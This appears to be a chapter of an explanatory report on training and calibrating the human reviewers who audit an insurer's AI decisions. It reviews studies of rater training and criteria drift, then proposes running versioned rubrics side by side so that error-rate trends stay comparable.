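In *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of attempts to prepare examiners or align their judgements. Most attempts at alignment used frame-of-reference training, in which examiners typically score recorded performances and then discuss what each score should mean. Some studies found modest gains in accuracy or consistency, while others found little change or stricter marking. The gains seemed clearest for borderline performances. In a 1980 experiment that the review describes, examiners scored the same videos twice, two months apart. Neither a 30-minute session nor a further two hours of group discussion significantly improved their agreement.

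Training that makes reviewers stricter can make error rates from before and after it hard to compare. If the insurer trains its whole team in April, the measured error rate may rise that month even if the AI makes no more errors than before. Reviewers could judge the same reference cases before and after the training to show how much of the rise it caused.

A randomised trial gives better evidence that training can work. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) assigned 36 physical therapists either to two 90-minute online sessions or to studying the scoring rubric alone. The table shows how well their scores agreed with the correct ones, measured by weighted kappa, separately for therapists who started below 0.6 and those who started at 0.6 or above.

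| | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low start, trained | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Low start, studied alone | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| High start, trained | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| High start, studied alone | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Training helped the therapists who had been inaccurate, and they kept most of their gain a month later. Part of it may have come from memory, because the trained group had discussed two of the three videos in the last test. Only eleven therapists started with high accuracy, too few to rule out a small benefit for people like them.

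People learn more from feedback on individual cases than from a summary of how harshly they judge. An examiner who learns that they mark half a point below their colleagues still doesn't know which marks to change. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who got corrective feedback identified the AI-written text 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got none. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, apparently because they stuck with a flawed strategy. An insurer that gives such feedback needs to choose the mix of cases carefully, because feedback on rare errors can make reviewers reluctant to flag.

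Whether training is online seems to matter less. Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers found no clear difference in the quality of essay marking between online and face-to-face training, but the online training was considerably faster (*The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*).

### Agreement three years after certification

The most encouraging long-term results come from children's mental health services in Ontario. Practitioners there rate how severely a child's problems affect eight areas of life, such as school and home, and must pass a test before using the scale. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012) compared practitioners' ratings of written case descriptions with expert ratings at certification, one year later and three years later. For the total score, the average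 correlation with the experts' ratings was about 0.99 each time. The largest lasting decline was on the self-harm scale, from 0.998 to 0.953 among practitioners whose own organisations had trained them. The researchers suggest that practitioners may drift on problems they seldom see, which would be a concern for an audit of rare errors.

By the third year, only 193 of the 315 practitioners trained by the central team remained, and only 32 of the 140 trained within their organisations. People who found the scale difficult or stopped using it may have been more likely to leave, which could make the programme look better than it was. The 315 may also have been unusual from the start, since all of them completed the exercise after one year, compared with 61% of the certified practitioners outside the study.

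The test was also easier than ordinary work, because practitioners knew they were being assessed and the case descriptions were written for training. Barwick and colleagues cite earlier research in which reliability was 0.90 on such descriptions but 0.66 on real case data. The correlation also would not have fallen if all the practitioners had become harsher by the same amount. The programme shows that people can remember a scoring system for years, especially with refresher exercises, but not whether they apply it in the same way to ordinary cases. The insurer could check that better by hiding reference cases in the queue than by holding an annual test.

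### Calibration sessions for people who judge AI output

Recent studies have tried similar sessions with people who evaluate AI. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, had seven psychology graduate students and trainees judge AI replies to people seeking mental-health support, then judge a second set after a workshop on their disagreements. Agreement with the experts' answers rose by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points for six reviewers and fell by 0.9 points for the seventh, whom the researchers dropped. The two largest gains were among reviewers who started with low agreement, as in the physical therapists' trial. But nobody judged the second set without attending the workshop, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier cases.

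In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two people classified the results of an analysis of why language models had failed. On programming tasks, they agreed on 47% of 19 cases before a calibration discussion and on 88% of 34 cases after it. The gain is large, but they could have agreed on a wrong interpretation. The study doesn't show how long the effect of the discussion lasts.

Reviewers can also still disagree widely after calibration. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute session with practice ratings and group discussion. The psychiatrists then rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. The study did not measure agreement before the session, so the session may have helped,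 but it did not produce one standard.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One gave high marks only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and scored 92% of replies at 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More practice might not settle this, because both understood the question but wanted different things from the AI.

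An organisation can settle it by writing the requirement into the rubric. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) likewise recommends refining the guidelines rather than retraining people when agreement is too low. Reviewers can then apply the same rule even if they would have chosen different ones. The organisation still has to defend its choice, and averaging the psychiatrists' scores would only have hidden the need to choose.

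How reviewers receive such decisions may matter too. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups that wrote test conversations for chatbots over about a year. One group was in direct contact with the researchers, and the other was an outside group that communicated through an intermediary. The first group wrote better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. The groups were also paid differently, and writing conversations is not the same as judging decisions. Still, an insurer that outsources its reviews should check that explanations of the rubric reach the reviewers intact.

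### When a changed standard is an improvement

All these methods assume the original standard is right. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) argue that people often can't specify a good standard before seeing an AI's outputs. They watched nine practitioners develop tests for an AI that picked out well-known names from tweets. The practitioners had to grade outputs to discover the criteria they needed for grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift".

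Some practitioners added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two had required every name in an answer to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require this of only most names. The sessions lasted little more than an hour, so criteria might settle with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would, because the criteria depended on the outputs, which change whenever someone changes the AI.

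An insurer's reviewers could learn in the same way. Suppose the rubric covers only whether a refusal is correct and cites the right clause. After reading fifty refusal letters, a reviewer notices that none explains how to appeal. Flagging such letters would raise the error rate but would also identify a real fault that nobody had thought to include in the rubric.

Customers' expectations can rise for good reasons as well. Chatbot Arena's voters grew harsher towards unchanged chatbots, perhaps because they had used better ones. If most insurers begin to explain refusals in plain language, a letter that only quotes the policy may no longer be good enough. Auditors who kept the same rubric for ten years could report excellent results for a service that customers reasonably consider poor.

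But experience can also lower a reviewer's standard. The two practitioners who changed "every" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have become used to the AI's mistakes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt about its participants, whose criteria may have changed in response to the particular outputs they saw. Students in the blue-dot experiments had nothing to learn about the dots, yet their judgements changed even when researchers warned them or paid them to be consistent.

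A useful test of a new criterion is whether the reviewer can state it and give a reason for it that doesn't depend on how often the AI fails. "The letter must explain how to appeal" passes this test, and colleagues can apply it to old letters. A reviewer who has simply started to flag more photographs may have no such rule. Reviewers who learn separately can also end up with conflicting standards. In Shankar and colleagues' study, one practitioner wanted the AI to extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike" and another did not, although both had a criterion against hashtags.

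### Why a trend needs a fixed standard

The opposing argument is that a trend has no clear meaning if the standard changes along the way. Suppose 5% of decisions fail in June. In July the reviewers start flagging letters that don't explain how to appeal, and 8% fail. The new requirement may be justified, but a manager would be wrong to conclude from the 3-point rise that the AI got worse. Exam boards rescore old answers to check whether the marking standard has changed in this way.

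A flexible standard is also easier to manipulate. An organisation could describe any convenient change to the standard as learning, much as consultants taught the SNAP reviewers to look for reasons to clear errors. Fixing the rubric in advance makes this harder, and means the AI's developers don't have to meet requirements nobody has told them about.

### Reporting both standards

The insurer can address most of both arguments if it changes the standard only on announced dates and applies the old and new versions side by side for a time. It numbers each version of the rubric and records the date, the reviewer's name and the version used with each verdict. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives an example of such a record for AI annotators. It includes a frozen, numbered set of test cases and dated checks against human answers. Agreement in the example falls from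 a kappa of 0.61 in August to 0.58 in October, which passes, and to 0.53 in November, which triggers a warning.

In July, reviewers would judge the sample under both versions of the rubric, and the insurer would publish both rates, 5% under the old version and 8% under the new one. The old series would end that month and the new one would begin. If the only change is an extra question, reviewers need to read each file only once, because the insurer can calculate the old rate by ignoring the answers to that question.

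Applying both versions of the rubric to the same 400 decisions also gives a more precise comparison. If all the extra flags come from the new question, the 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. If the insurer instead applied the old rubric to half the sample and the new rubric to the other half, the margin would be about 4.8 points.

Drift is harder to handle when reviewers have reinterpreted the question. A reviewer who now considers a blurred photograph sufficient evidence may not be able to return to the old standard. The insurer could keep a set of decided examples for each standard and have different reviewers apply each one, but it would then have to separate the effect of the standards from differences between the reviewers.

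The insurer should not use the gap measured in July as a permanent correction. Suppose the developers add appeal instructions to every letter in August, and the rate under the new rubric falls from 8% to 5%. Subtracting July's 3 points would suggest that the rate under the old rubric had fallen to 2%, when it is still 5% because nothing else has improved. The insurer can avoid this mistake by continuing to report the old questions separately. It can also extend the new series backwards by having reviewers judge some earlier samples under the new rubric.

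This arrangement meets the demand for a fixed standard only when the change is deliberate. Reviewers can still become harsher while the version stays the same, so the insurer also needs fixed reference cases. The old series must also end eventually, for example when a change in the law makes the old rubric unusable. Each link between versions adds some error to a long comparison.

Those who see drift as learning get a standard that can improve, but only when the rubric is revised. Until then, a reviewer may have to pass a decision they now think is wrong. One of Shankar's practitioners had the opposite problem and gave acceptable outputs bad grades to stay consistent with earlier grades. The insurer can reduce the harm from waiting by giving reviewers a separate field for faults the current rubric doesn't cover. It can then send the customer a better letter immediately, leave the official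 verdict unchanged, and revise the rubric when the same fault keeps appearing in that field.
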